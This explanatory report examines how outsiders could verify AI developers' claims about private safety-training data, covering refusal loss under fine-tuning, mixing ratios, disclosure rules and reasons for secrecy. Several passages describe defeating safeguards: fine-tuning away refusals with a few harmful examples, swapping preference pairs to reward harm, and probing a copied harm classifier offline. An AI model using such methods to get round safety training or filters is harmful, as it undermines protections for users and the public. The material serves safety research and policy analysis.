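# Independent verification of unreleased safety-training data

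## What a safety-data recipe is and what developers claim for it

Companies that build large language models train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and often credit the result to particular sets of training examples. Most companies keep these examples private. Independent verification of unreleased safety-training data means checking, from outside the company, whether a developer's claims about such examples are true. Some claims are much harder to check than others because of what the examples do during training and how many other ingredients are used with them.

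### How models learn to refuse, and why they stop

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast and mostly uncurated collection. At this stage, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, point out, the model cannot follow instructions and has no safety guardrails. Fine-tuning comes next. The developer continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts and responses, and adjusts the model's parameters so that those responses become more probable. For one example, the quantity to minimise is

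loss(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, the y's are the tokens (word fragments) of the desired response, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to each token given everything before it.

Developers can use the same procedure to train a model to refuse. They add harmful prompts paired with safe refusals to the ordinary examples and, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes, minimise the same loss over both. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give responses that human raters prefer.

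Customers often fine-tune the finished model again on their own examples. A common method that takes little compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters.

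This later training can undo refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers. The harmful-response rate is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, which here means one with the worst possible score. It rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2.

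Not all harmless data has this effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer models, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It gave an explanation after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. Chance also affects the results. Versions that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

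Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might simply conflict. Cao and colleagues found evidence against forgetting, at least in its simplest form. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer, however, harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side. The fine-tuned models therefore still carry information about harm but refuse less, though the classifier can't show whether they use that information. Hsiung and colleagues studied the original safety data and found that refusals declined faster when it resembled the later task data, with differences of up to about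 ten percentage points in harmful answers. Two models with similar test results at release may therefore differ in safety after fine-tuning because of data that no customer has seen.

### Mixing safety examples into the task data

The common remedy is to combine safety examples with the task examples in the fine-tuning set, creating a safety mixture. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early one in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They drew 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, reviewed these by hand, and added between 100 and 2,000 of the resulting examples to 20,000 from Alpaca. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the total, made the model substantially safer without significantly reducing its performance on standard benchmarks. Adding too many safety examples made it refuse harmless questions that contained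 alarming words, such as how to kill weeds.

Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to the fine-tuning data of models that had no safety training. This helps less with a model that already refuses harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing in 250, 500 and 1,000 of the same safety examples reduced the rate to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still far above the original, and the last 500 examples brought no further improvement.

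### The parts of a recipe

A safety-data recipe is everything needed to produce a safety-training set: the prompts, the responses, the filters, the code that samples from them, the mixing ratio and the training settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, documents one. The first fine-tuning set for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model holds 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, about 4%, are safety examples from three public collections. The developers reused the safety prompts from an earlier project and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write the reasoning and the answers. They filtered the whole set on several criteria, trained for two passes, and took a weighted average of two versions trained at different learning rates, so an outsider would need much more than the prompts to reproduce the resulting model.

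Prompts determine which situations the model learns to tell apart, and the harmless ones matter as much as the harmful ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set that includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full set refused 1.6% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 54.4% when trained on only the harmful part. When it was trained on only the plainly worded prompts, harmful jailbreaks succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% with the full set. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one harmless look-alike for every hard harmful prompt cut mistaken refusals of jailbreak-style requests by 22 to 35 percentage points, but the harmful-response rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 2.1% to 5.1%.

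Models learn from the responses in safety data, so bad responses can teach them the wrong behavior. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. With no safety data, the harmful-response rate averaged 20.24%. Random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, lowered it to 7.50%, but random examples from BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, raised it to 59.23%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy samples. An outsider told only that a developer "added 1% safety data" could not tell whether the data had made the model more or less safe.

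A harm classifier, a model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or safe, sorts good responses from bad. *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, uses such a classifier to keep only examples in which the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. One comparison method in *DataRx* gives a rough idea of how much this filtering helps. It used the classifier from *WildGuard* (2024), whose developers documented its 86,759 training items, to select real refusals of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and then sampled evenly across types of hazard. The rate was 27.89% instead of 59.23%, though the even sampling may account for part of the difference. When a developer withholds the classifier, nobody else can rebuild the filtered set, even from the same raw pool. If the same classifier also graded the results, nobody else knows exactly what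 "harmful" meant in the reported rate.

Sampling code determines which examples enter the mixture, how often and in what order. The *DataRx* results suggest that it matters a great deal. With the amount of safety data held fixed, random selection from the good pool, Aegis, gave 7.50%. Choosing the examples with the longest responses gave 53.74%, far worse than adding no safety data at all. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, which favours prompts where the model's own answer falls furthest short of the safe reference answer, gave 4.31%.

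The mixing ratio, r, is the share of training examples that are safety examples. Published values run from about 1% in *DataRx* to half in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), whose balanced set of 10,000 records takes 33% from WildJailbreak and 17% from a second safety source. A higher ratio does not always make a model safer. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), which has the model generate its own substitute safety data, found that r = 0.1 was enough. As r rose toward 0.3, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak prompts went from 0.86% to 8.07% after mathematics training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, varied only the share of general data and found that safety slipped once that share reached 40%. But with 16 test prompts per setting, a single answer moves the score by six points, so a study this small is weak evidence of where safety starts to decline.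 A ratio reported alone is also ambiguous, because a developer may or may not count harmless look-alikes as safety examples.

Training settings determine how much the data changes the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models they tried. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so an ordinary customer has a reason to choose it. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, reduces safety more than LoRA does. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three everyday instruction datasets, the model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

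### The arithmetic of a mixture

If a share r of the examples are safety examples, the average loss over the mixture is (1 − r) × L_task + r × L_safety. Dividing by the constant (1 − r) leaves the minimum where it was and gives the form that Fang and colleagues use:

L_task + λ L_safety, with λ = r / (1 − r)

The mixing ratio thus works as a weight on safety relative to the task. At r = 0.1 the weight λ is about 0.11; at r = 0.5 it is 1. (The identity counts examples. Code that averages the loss over tokens gives long responses more weight, so the effective λ depends on the implementation too.)

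Consider an invented case. A developer fine-tunes on 10,000 examples at r = 0.1, which makes 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 task examples. The safety pool is large, and 8% of it consists of hard cases, prompts that the model currently answers unsafely. Random sampling brings in about 80 hard cases. Balanced sampling, half hard and half easy, brings in 500, provided the pool holds that many. The pool, r and λ are identical in both recipes. What differs is the content of L_safety:

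L_safety = h × L_hard + (1 − h) × L_easy

with h = 0.08 under random sampling and h = 0.5 under balanced sampling. The weight of the hard cases relative to the task loss is λh, about 0.009 in the first recipe and 0.056 in the second, a sixfold difference that appears nowhere in a description of the data and the ratio.

The proportions are realistic, since Fang and colleagues report that unsafe responses usually make up less than 10% of their pool, and they balance hard and easy cases for that reason. The choice between hard and easy prompts also affects how the trained model behaves. Zhang and colleagues split harmful prompts from Aegis into those that a model already refused (easy) and those that it answered unsafely (hard). They gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its target and trained on each group separately. For all three models they tried, training on the hard prompts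 gave the safer result. Because the refusal text was constant, the choice of prompts must account for the gap.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose that an invented developer publishes four sentences about a model, Heron, and a dataset, SafeMix.

A provenance claim identifies the dataset that went into a model, as in "We fine-tuned Heron on SafeMix." A content claim describes the dataset's properties, as in "SafeMix contains no information on building weapons." An effect claim attributes a change to the data, as in "The safety examples in SafeMix cut Heron's harmful-response rate from 14% to 2%." An outcome claim describes how the finished model behaves, as in "Heron gives harmful answers to no more than 2% of prompts in a standard test."

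Each claim can be true while others are false. Heron might pass the test because of earlier training unrelated to SafeMix. The developer might have used SafeMix exactly as stated, and the classifier that screened it for weapons information might still have missed some. The effect claim is the hardest to support, because it compares Heron with a model that may not exist, one trained with the same task data and settings but no safety examples. A single pair of runs would not settle it either, because results also vary between random seeds. Heron's fall of 12 points is larger than the median gap that Cao and colleagues measured between seeds, but less than half the largest.

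Others can check a result by reproduction, which means rerunning the developer's own data and code, or by replication, which means testing the same claim with newly built data and code. Bianchi and colleagues released their datasets and evaluation pipeline, which makes reproduction possible. Qi and colleagues withheld their harmful test prompts as too dangerous to publish, but reported additional results on public prompts. Others can rerun the fine-tuning and check those additional results, but they cannot reproduce the 31.8% figure without the withheld prompts.

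A failed reproduction is strong evidence against the original result, while a successful one may only repeat the original's mistakes. Replication avoids those mistakes, but a failed replication is hard to interpret. If the choice of sampling rule can move the harmful-response rate from 4% to 54%, an outsider who guessed the rule and got a bad model has learned little about the developer's claim. A successful replication supports the idea that such mixtures work, but it doesn't show that the developer's own data produced its model's behaviour.

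Outside evaluators can seldom reproduce a developer's safety training. Fang and colleagues observe that developers rarely disclose their original safety data, even for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An outside evaluator usually has the finished model, some description of the recipe and perhaps negotiated access to internal records. Which of the four claims can that evaluator check, and with what access?

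## What developers publish and what rules require

An outside evaluator begins with whatever the developer has published about its safety data, which may be a paragraph in a technical report or the complete set of training examples. Conference rules and laws set some minimum requirements, but few apply specifically to safety data, and the more detailed disclosures that laws require go to regulators instead of the public.

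### Levels of release

A prose description is the least informative kind of release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. Eight companies listed the safety measures they apply after pre-training, and five of those matched the measures to particular risks. OpenAI was one of the five, but it disclosed none of the basic properties of its training data that the index covers, such as size or subject areas. Readers can therefore learn which risks OpenAI trained its model against, but almost nothing about the training examples.

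Some researchers release code without data. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) comes with code for a method that restores refusals in reasoning models, but no models or datasets. Outsiders lose little in this case because the method takes its harmful prompts and reasoning examples from public collections. If a company released only the code for a method that used private prompts, outsiders would lack the data needed to run it.

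Developers can also release most of a dataset and hold back the dangerous part. In *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model writes its own safety data. The researchers tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, sample its answer, and keep the answer only if Llama-Guard-3, a public harm classifier, labels it safe. They released the code, the resulting data and the trained LoRA matrices, but not the harmful prompts. This omission matters less because the prompts came from SafeChain, an existing public dataset, so an outsider can still rebuild something close to the full set.

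Gated release gives the data only to people who meet certain conditions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, distributes WildJailbreak to users who accept its guidelines on responsible use. Companies can also give access only to particular outsiders. Wan and colleagues, for instance, awarded IBM a point for giving a third party direct access to its training data.

Many large developers release their models' weights. Fang and colleagues used four such models. OLMo 2 came with its original safety data, but Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did not. Anyone can test the latter three, fine-tune them and examine their internal states, but outsiders cannot look up which examples taught them to refuse. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the newer Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the size of the training data but none of the other four properties scored.

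Ai2 released OLMo 2 in full in 2024, publishing the weights and the training corpus, including the data used after pre-training. Fang and colleagues could therefore fine-tune the model on five ordinary tasks with its original safety data mixed in. The harmful-response rate averaged 0.60%, compared with 0.95% when they added no safety data. Adding public substitutes was worse than adding nothing, with rates of 2.53% for Aegis and 14.01% for BeaverTails. Only Meta could run the comparison with the original data for Llama 3.

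Ai2 continued this practice with Olmo 3 in 2025, releasing the data and code for each stage of training along with intermediate versions of the model. Apertus, a 2025 model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, came with training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that prepare its data. Full release makes a content claim easy to check, since anyone can search the files. Proving a provenance claim also requires showing that the published files are the ones that produced the model, and retraining a large model to test this is expensive.

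### Conference rules

Major conferences put some pressure on researchers to share data and code. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, ethics and the release of data and code. It encourages authors to submit code, but instructs reviewers in its handbook that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

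One question on the checklist printed in Li and colleagues is whether the paper provides open access to data and code, with instructions sufficient to reproduce the main results. Under the accompanying guidelines, authors may answer "No" if they explain why, and reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. The organisers still expect some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results. For a closed model, access limited to registered users can be enough.

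A "Yes" on the checklist is not very informative either. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both answered "Yes", but the first group cited only their code, while the second cited code, datasets and trained matrices. An evaluator who counted answers would put the two papers in the same category.

Another checklist question concerns safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse. The guidelines recommend controls such as access restrictions, usage rules or safety filters. Lee and colleagues cited their decision to withhold harmful prompts as one of their safeguards. For safety data, this question conflicts with the one on open data, because publishing more of a harmful-prompt collection improves the answer on open data but makes the safeguards question harder to answer.

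The rules are stricter when the dataset is itself the contribution. In its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to make new datasets public by the deadline for final papers, and may remove a paper if they don't. It allows gated access only where the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records. Access must be open to a large section of the public and last for years, and requests must be answered quickly. Authors may keep a private test set to stop future models from training on it, but the public portion must be the main contribution. A company that wants credit for a new safety dataset therefore has to publish it, though it can still use a private dataset to demonstrate a new training method in the main track.

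Security researchers have dealt with dangerous material for longer, and some of their conferences put the burden of proof on authors who withhold it. They call the code, data and other materials behind a paper its artifacts. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, report that all top-tier security conferences now have policies on artifacts, though these differ a good deal in strength:

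- USENIX requires authors submitting to its 2026 security symposium to list every artifact needed to evaluate the paper and to make it available at submission. Authors who withhold something must explain why. Acceptable reasons include licensing restrictions, harm to study subjects and the risk that attackers would use a method before defences are in place.
- ACM CCS expects authors to share artifacts whenever this is legally, ethically and practically possible.
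- IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors of accepted papers to share.
- NDSS leaves the submission of artifacts for evaluation optional.

USENIX has the strictest of these policies and rejects even conditionally accepted papers if their authors withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason. secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, a guide for authors on artifact evaluation, leaves that judgment to the reviewers. If they find the reason insufficient, the authors must provide the artifact or have their paper rejected. If a rule like this applied to safety-data recipes, authors might have a good reason to withhold a list of prompts about weapons, but it would be harder to use that reason to withhold the sampling code or the mixing ratio.

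None of this binds a company that publishes its own technical report and submits it nowhere, which is how most large models appear.

### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few widely used models to have gone through formal peer review. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model's weights in January 2025, and in September *Nature* published a revised paper on it, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, along with the referees' reports. The referees asked for more information about the training data, including whether the model had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. They also asked for more information about safety, which the earlier version had barely discussed.

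R1's developers added a fuller account of the kinds of data they had used and an evaluation comparing the model's safety with that of rival models. They said they had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used in pre-training could contain text from other models. The published paper also describes a safety reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The developers trained it on 106,000 prompts with answers they had labelled safe or unsafe under their own guidelines.

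The referees' questions led DeepSeek to add numbers to its description and make its content and outcome claims more specific. But DeepSeek did not release the 106,000 labelled examples, and the referees did not retrain the model. Outsiders still cannot test the effect claim because, without the examples, they cannot compare models trained with and without them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

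Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on transparency since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. They contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on another six from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people scored every indicator for every company and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average. Companies receive a point for disclosing relevant information, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

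The average score was 40.69 out of 100. Companies scored lowest on data properties, which covers the data's size, languages and subject areas, third-party access to it, and whether the description would allow someone to replicate it. They averaged 15% in this area, and eight of the 13 scored zero. IBM raised the average by earning all five available points; the other twelve companies averaged about 8%. Companies averaged 31% on data acquisition.

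These indicators would miss most safety data anyway. Wan and colleagues ask only for the five largest sources of each type of data by volume. This sensibly keeps the reports manageable, but safety sets are small, making up only about 4% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples. A company could probably earn every point for data acquisition without mentioning its safety examples.

Eight of the 13 companies listed their safety measures, five matched them to risks, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well the measures worked. Those evaluations are the nearest thing in the index to evidence for an effect claim. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such an evaluation. This was one of the few points that IBM missed in scoring 95 overall, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic and OpenAI did as well as IBM on safety measures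 but scored zero on data properties.

Average scores rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes in measurement. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 indicators, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score at 14.

Other evidence suggests that companies did become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Only about half of the companies disclosed the stages of training and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier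 editions. Outsiders who don't know the stages can't tell which of them used safety data.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM operates under the same law and earned every point, so they conclude that much of the variation reflects companies' choices. They do not expect market forces to improve many of the weakest areas, and they raise the possibility of regulation.

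### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires one set of disclosures for the public and another for regulators. For the public, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it includes safety data, but it requires little detail. Providers name large public datasets, disclose their use of synthetic data and give the total amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If each of Olmo 3's 89,642 safety examples were 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 90 million tokens. A developer training on several trillion tokens could remove them all and stay in the same band. Providers also describe in general terms how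 they removed illegal content, but they need not reveal trade secrets or publish any classifier they used.

Regulators can get more, because providers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the main design choices in training, the origin of the data, the number of data points and the methods used to select and filter them. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it must also describe adversarial testing and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. These requirements cover much of how a developer makes and uses safety data, but they call for a description rather than the data itself. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include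 source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

Officials must protect the trade secrets they receive, so an independent researcher gains little from the confidential documents. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, but the difference came mostly from disclosures about how people may use their models and had little to do with training data.

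California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is the US law that most directly addresses training data. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the purpose of each dataset, the approximate number of data points, any cleaning or modification, and any use of synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers safety data too. A summary could comply without including the sampling code, the mixing ratio or the name of the harm classifier. The law does not give the public a right to inspect the underlying data.

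SB 53, another California law in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing these risks, along with summaries of their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but the law does not require them to disclose safety datasets.

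SB 53 does, however, prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If Heron's invented developer were large enough to fall under the law and knowingly made a false claim that SafeMix had stopped the model from helping with biological weapons, the state could seek a penalty. A false claim about Heron's refusals of ordinary harmful requests would probably fall outside this provision. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and they may be the only people who know both the claim and the data.

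New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act's main requirements concern risk management, and a company could meet them without disclosing its safety data, sampling code or classifier.

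Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors might see internal records that no public summary contains, but whether those include training data will depend on the scope of the audits. An auditor checking that a company followed its own safety framework would need to examine the mixture of safety-training data only if the framework relied on it.

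The table shows how these norms and laws apply to the main parts of a recipe and to the test results that developers cite for it. "On request" means that the AI Office can obtain the information but the public can't.

| Artifact | Conference rules | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts and responses | USENIX: share or justify. NeurIPS main track: a justified "No" is acceptable | Public: broad summary. On request: origin, selection and main characteristics | Public: high-level summary | No direct requirement; Illinois audits might reach them |
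| Sampling code and mixing ratio | Same rules as for data | On request: description of selection methods. Source code possible in a Commission evaluation | Approximate dataset sizes only | No direct requirement; Illinois audits might reach them |
| Harm classifier | Same rules, if needed to evaluate the paper | Public: general account of removing illegal content. On request: filtering methods | Public: whether and why the developer cleaned the data | No direct requirement; Illinois audits might reach it |
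| Safety test results | Enough detail to support the paper's claims | On request: evaluation results | Not covered | SB 53: public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

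## Why developers withhold safety data

Under current rules, most safety data stays private unless a developer chooses to publish it. The two main reasons developers give for withholding it are that publication could help someone cause harm and that it could help a competitor. They often give these reasons together, although each applies to different parts of a training recipe.

### What the companies say

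In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons why it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of this information "could be useful to malicious actors", and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The passage therefore lists training information as an example of commercially sensitive material rather than material that malicious actors could use.

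In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) had already given these two grounds for redacting text, but it allowed commercial redactions only where the public benefit of disclosure was too small to justify publishing the text. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies signed in Seoul in 2024, contain a similar condition. Fortune (2025) reported that signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should still share the fuller version with their home governments. Google had just released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and it did not answer direct questions about whether US or UK government evaluators had received the model. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Google was meeting its commitment to share information with governments.

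Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 transparency index, records the company's answers about Claude 4. In response to 23 of the 34 questions about the resources used to build the model, Anthropic said some or all of the information was proprietary. Those 23 questions covered the size and subject areas of the training data, the filtering techniques, the training code and water consumption, among other topics. Anthropic gave a security reason for only one of the 34, about its organisation chart, which it thought might put employees at risk.

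Other companies explain less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no reason for OpenAI's silence on data size, composition and outside access. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, where it might have given a reason. At Google DeepMind, the plainest statement comes from researchers rather than company policy. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) says that developers' alignment data is usually considered "a significant competitive asset". In the paper, alignment data includes mathematics and reasoning examples as well as safety data.

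On this evidence, companies mostly give commercial reasons for keeping training data secret. The security arguments still deserve separate treatment, because some are strong for particular artifacts.

### Hazardous content

A developer that wants a model to refuse questions about weapons may need to write realistic examples of such questions, and a detailed question can be informative even without an answer. This is a good reason to withhold expert-written prompts about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It is a much weaker reason to withhold prompts about fraud or hate speech, since anyone can already download large collections of them, such as BeaverTails.

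The case for withholding data depends on how much its release would add to what attackers already have. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies AI browser agents from their behaviour on web pages, applied this test to its own data and published everything, because anyone could retrain its classifiers from a small number of examples and restrictions would slow down defenders without much hindering attackers. A developer could apply the same test to a set of weapons prompts and reach the opposite conclusion. Even if every fact in the set is public somewhere, experts have gathered them and sorted them by severity, which saves an attacker work.

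Governments already handle some of this material by sharing test results but not the tests themselves. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude for nuclear risks and, according to the system card that Stanford CRFM quotes, gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore relies on a test that it can't fully inspect. Anthropic could offer outsiders similar information about its weapons data, such as the number of prompts on each broad topic and the share that experts reviewed.

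Dangerous prompts are no reason to withhold the harmless look-alikes or the mixing ratio.

### Reusing refusal data to train harmful behaviour

Attackers might also use safety data to train a model to do the opposite. How much it would help them depends on the format. In preference training, each example contains a prompt x, a safe answer and a harmful one. The developer trains a scoring function s to minimise

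loss = −log σ(s(x, y_safe) − s(x, y_harmful))

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe answer's score rises above the harmful one's. Anyone who swaps the two answers can use the same data and code to reward harm. A set that contains only prompts and refusals is less useful to an attacker, who would have to find or write the harmful answers.

Attackers with permission to fine-tune a model hardly need a developer's private set, however. Qi and colleagues overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Zhang and colleagues made a model less safe using random examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Developers still have good reason to withhold the harmful answers, which may contain dangerous details, but they could publish the refusals.

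### Classifiers and Kerckhoffs's principle

Some harm classifiers filter training data before the model exists, while others screen live conversations, and the two uses carry different risks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen live conversations to block a narrow range of information about weapons. If Anthropic published a live classifier, attackers could test disguised requests on their own computers and send Claude only the ones that got past it.

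The standard objection to this kind of secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. Designs tend to leak, and a key is far easier to replace than a whole design. Publishing a design also lets friendly experts find mistakes in it.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies to much of a safety-data recipe. If a model's refusals stopped working once people knew a setting such as r = 0.1, the model would be unsafe even if the setting stayed secret. The same is true of most sampling code.

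Developers can publish a cipher's design because its security depends on a separate secret key, but a learned classifier has no such key. Its parameters are the whole mechanism, and replacing them means training it again. It also makes mistakes that a patient attacker can find, and an error rate of a few percent, which would be ruinous in a cipher, is normal in a classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes several classifiers that Anthropic researchers built to find documents about weapons of mass destruction. The best had an F1 score of 0.96 on artificial test documents. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

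Keeping a safety filter secret can make it harder to attack. Suppose a live filter wrongly passes one disguised request in a thousand, and each attempt is independent. An attacker with a copy of the filter can try 10,000 requests without the company seeing and expect about ten to pass. Without a copy, the attacker must use the product, and the company closes the account after 20 blocked attempts. The chance of getting a request through before the account is closed is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. The attacker can open more accounts, so secrecy offers much less protection if the company doesn't notice repeated attempts.

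This reasoning applies less to a classifier that only filters training data. Attackers with a copy could see which hazardous documents the filter had missed, but they would still have to get the information out of the model. However, Chen and colleagues built their chosen filter with the Constitutional Classifier method, so publishing it might help people attack the live classifier.

Meta has released the weights of its guard model, Llama Guard, and the Allen Institute for AI has released those of its own, WildGuard. Researchers use both to filter data and grade answers, even though attackers can study them too. Their release made experiments such as those of Lee and colleagues much easier to repeat. But these releases don't show that releasing a classifier that protects against biological weapons would be safe, because the public models screen mainly for more ordinary harms, and a company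 that uses one can add private filters behind it.

Outsiders can also test a classifier without a copy of it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bug bounties that the company ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, rewarding people who found ways past them. OpenAI names its Moderation API among the tools that keep harmful material out of its training data, and outside developers can send text to the API and see how it is labelled. An evaluator could use such a service to measure error rates on new examples. Neither bug bounties nor API access would show how the classifier had labelled the real training set.

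Written labelling rules are safer to publish than parameters. Chen and colleagues point readers to an example of the "constitution" that defines harmful content for their classifiers. Outsiders can learn from such rules roughly what the developer meant by "harmful", but little about where the classifier fails. Chen and colleagues also published that their filter removed documents scoring above 0.939, but outsiders can't use that threshold without the classifier that produces the scores.

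### Keyword lists

Some filters search for particular words. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of names connected with weapons of mass destruction and scored each document by how densely those names appeared. They described the method and its results but did not publish the list. An attacker could use such a list to find the topics that worry experts most, including some a beginner would not know to look up.

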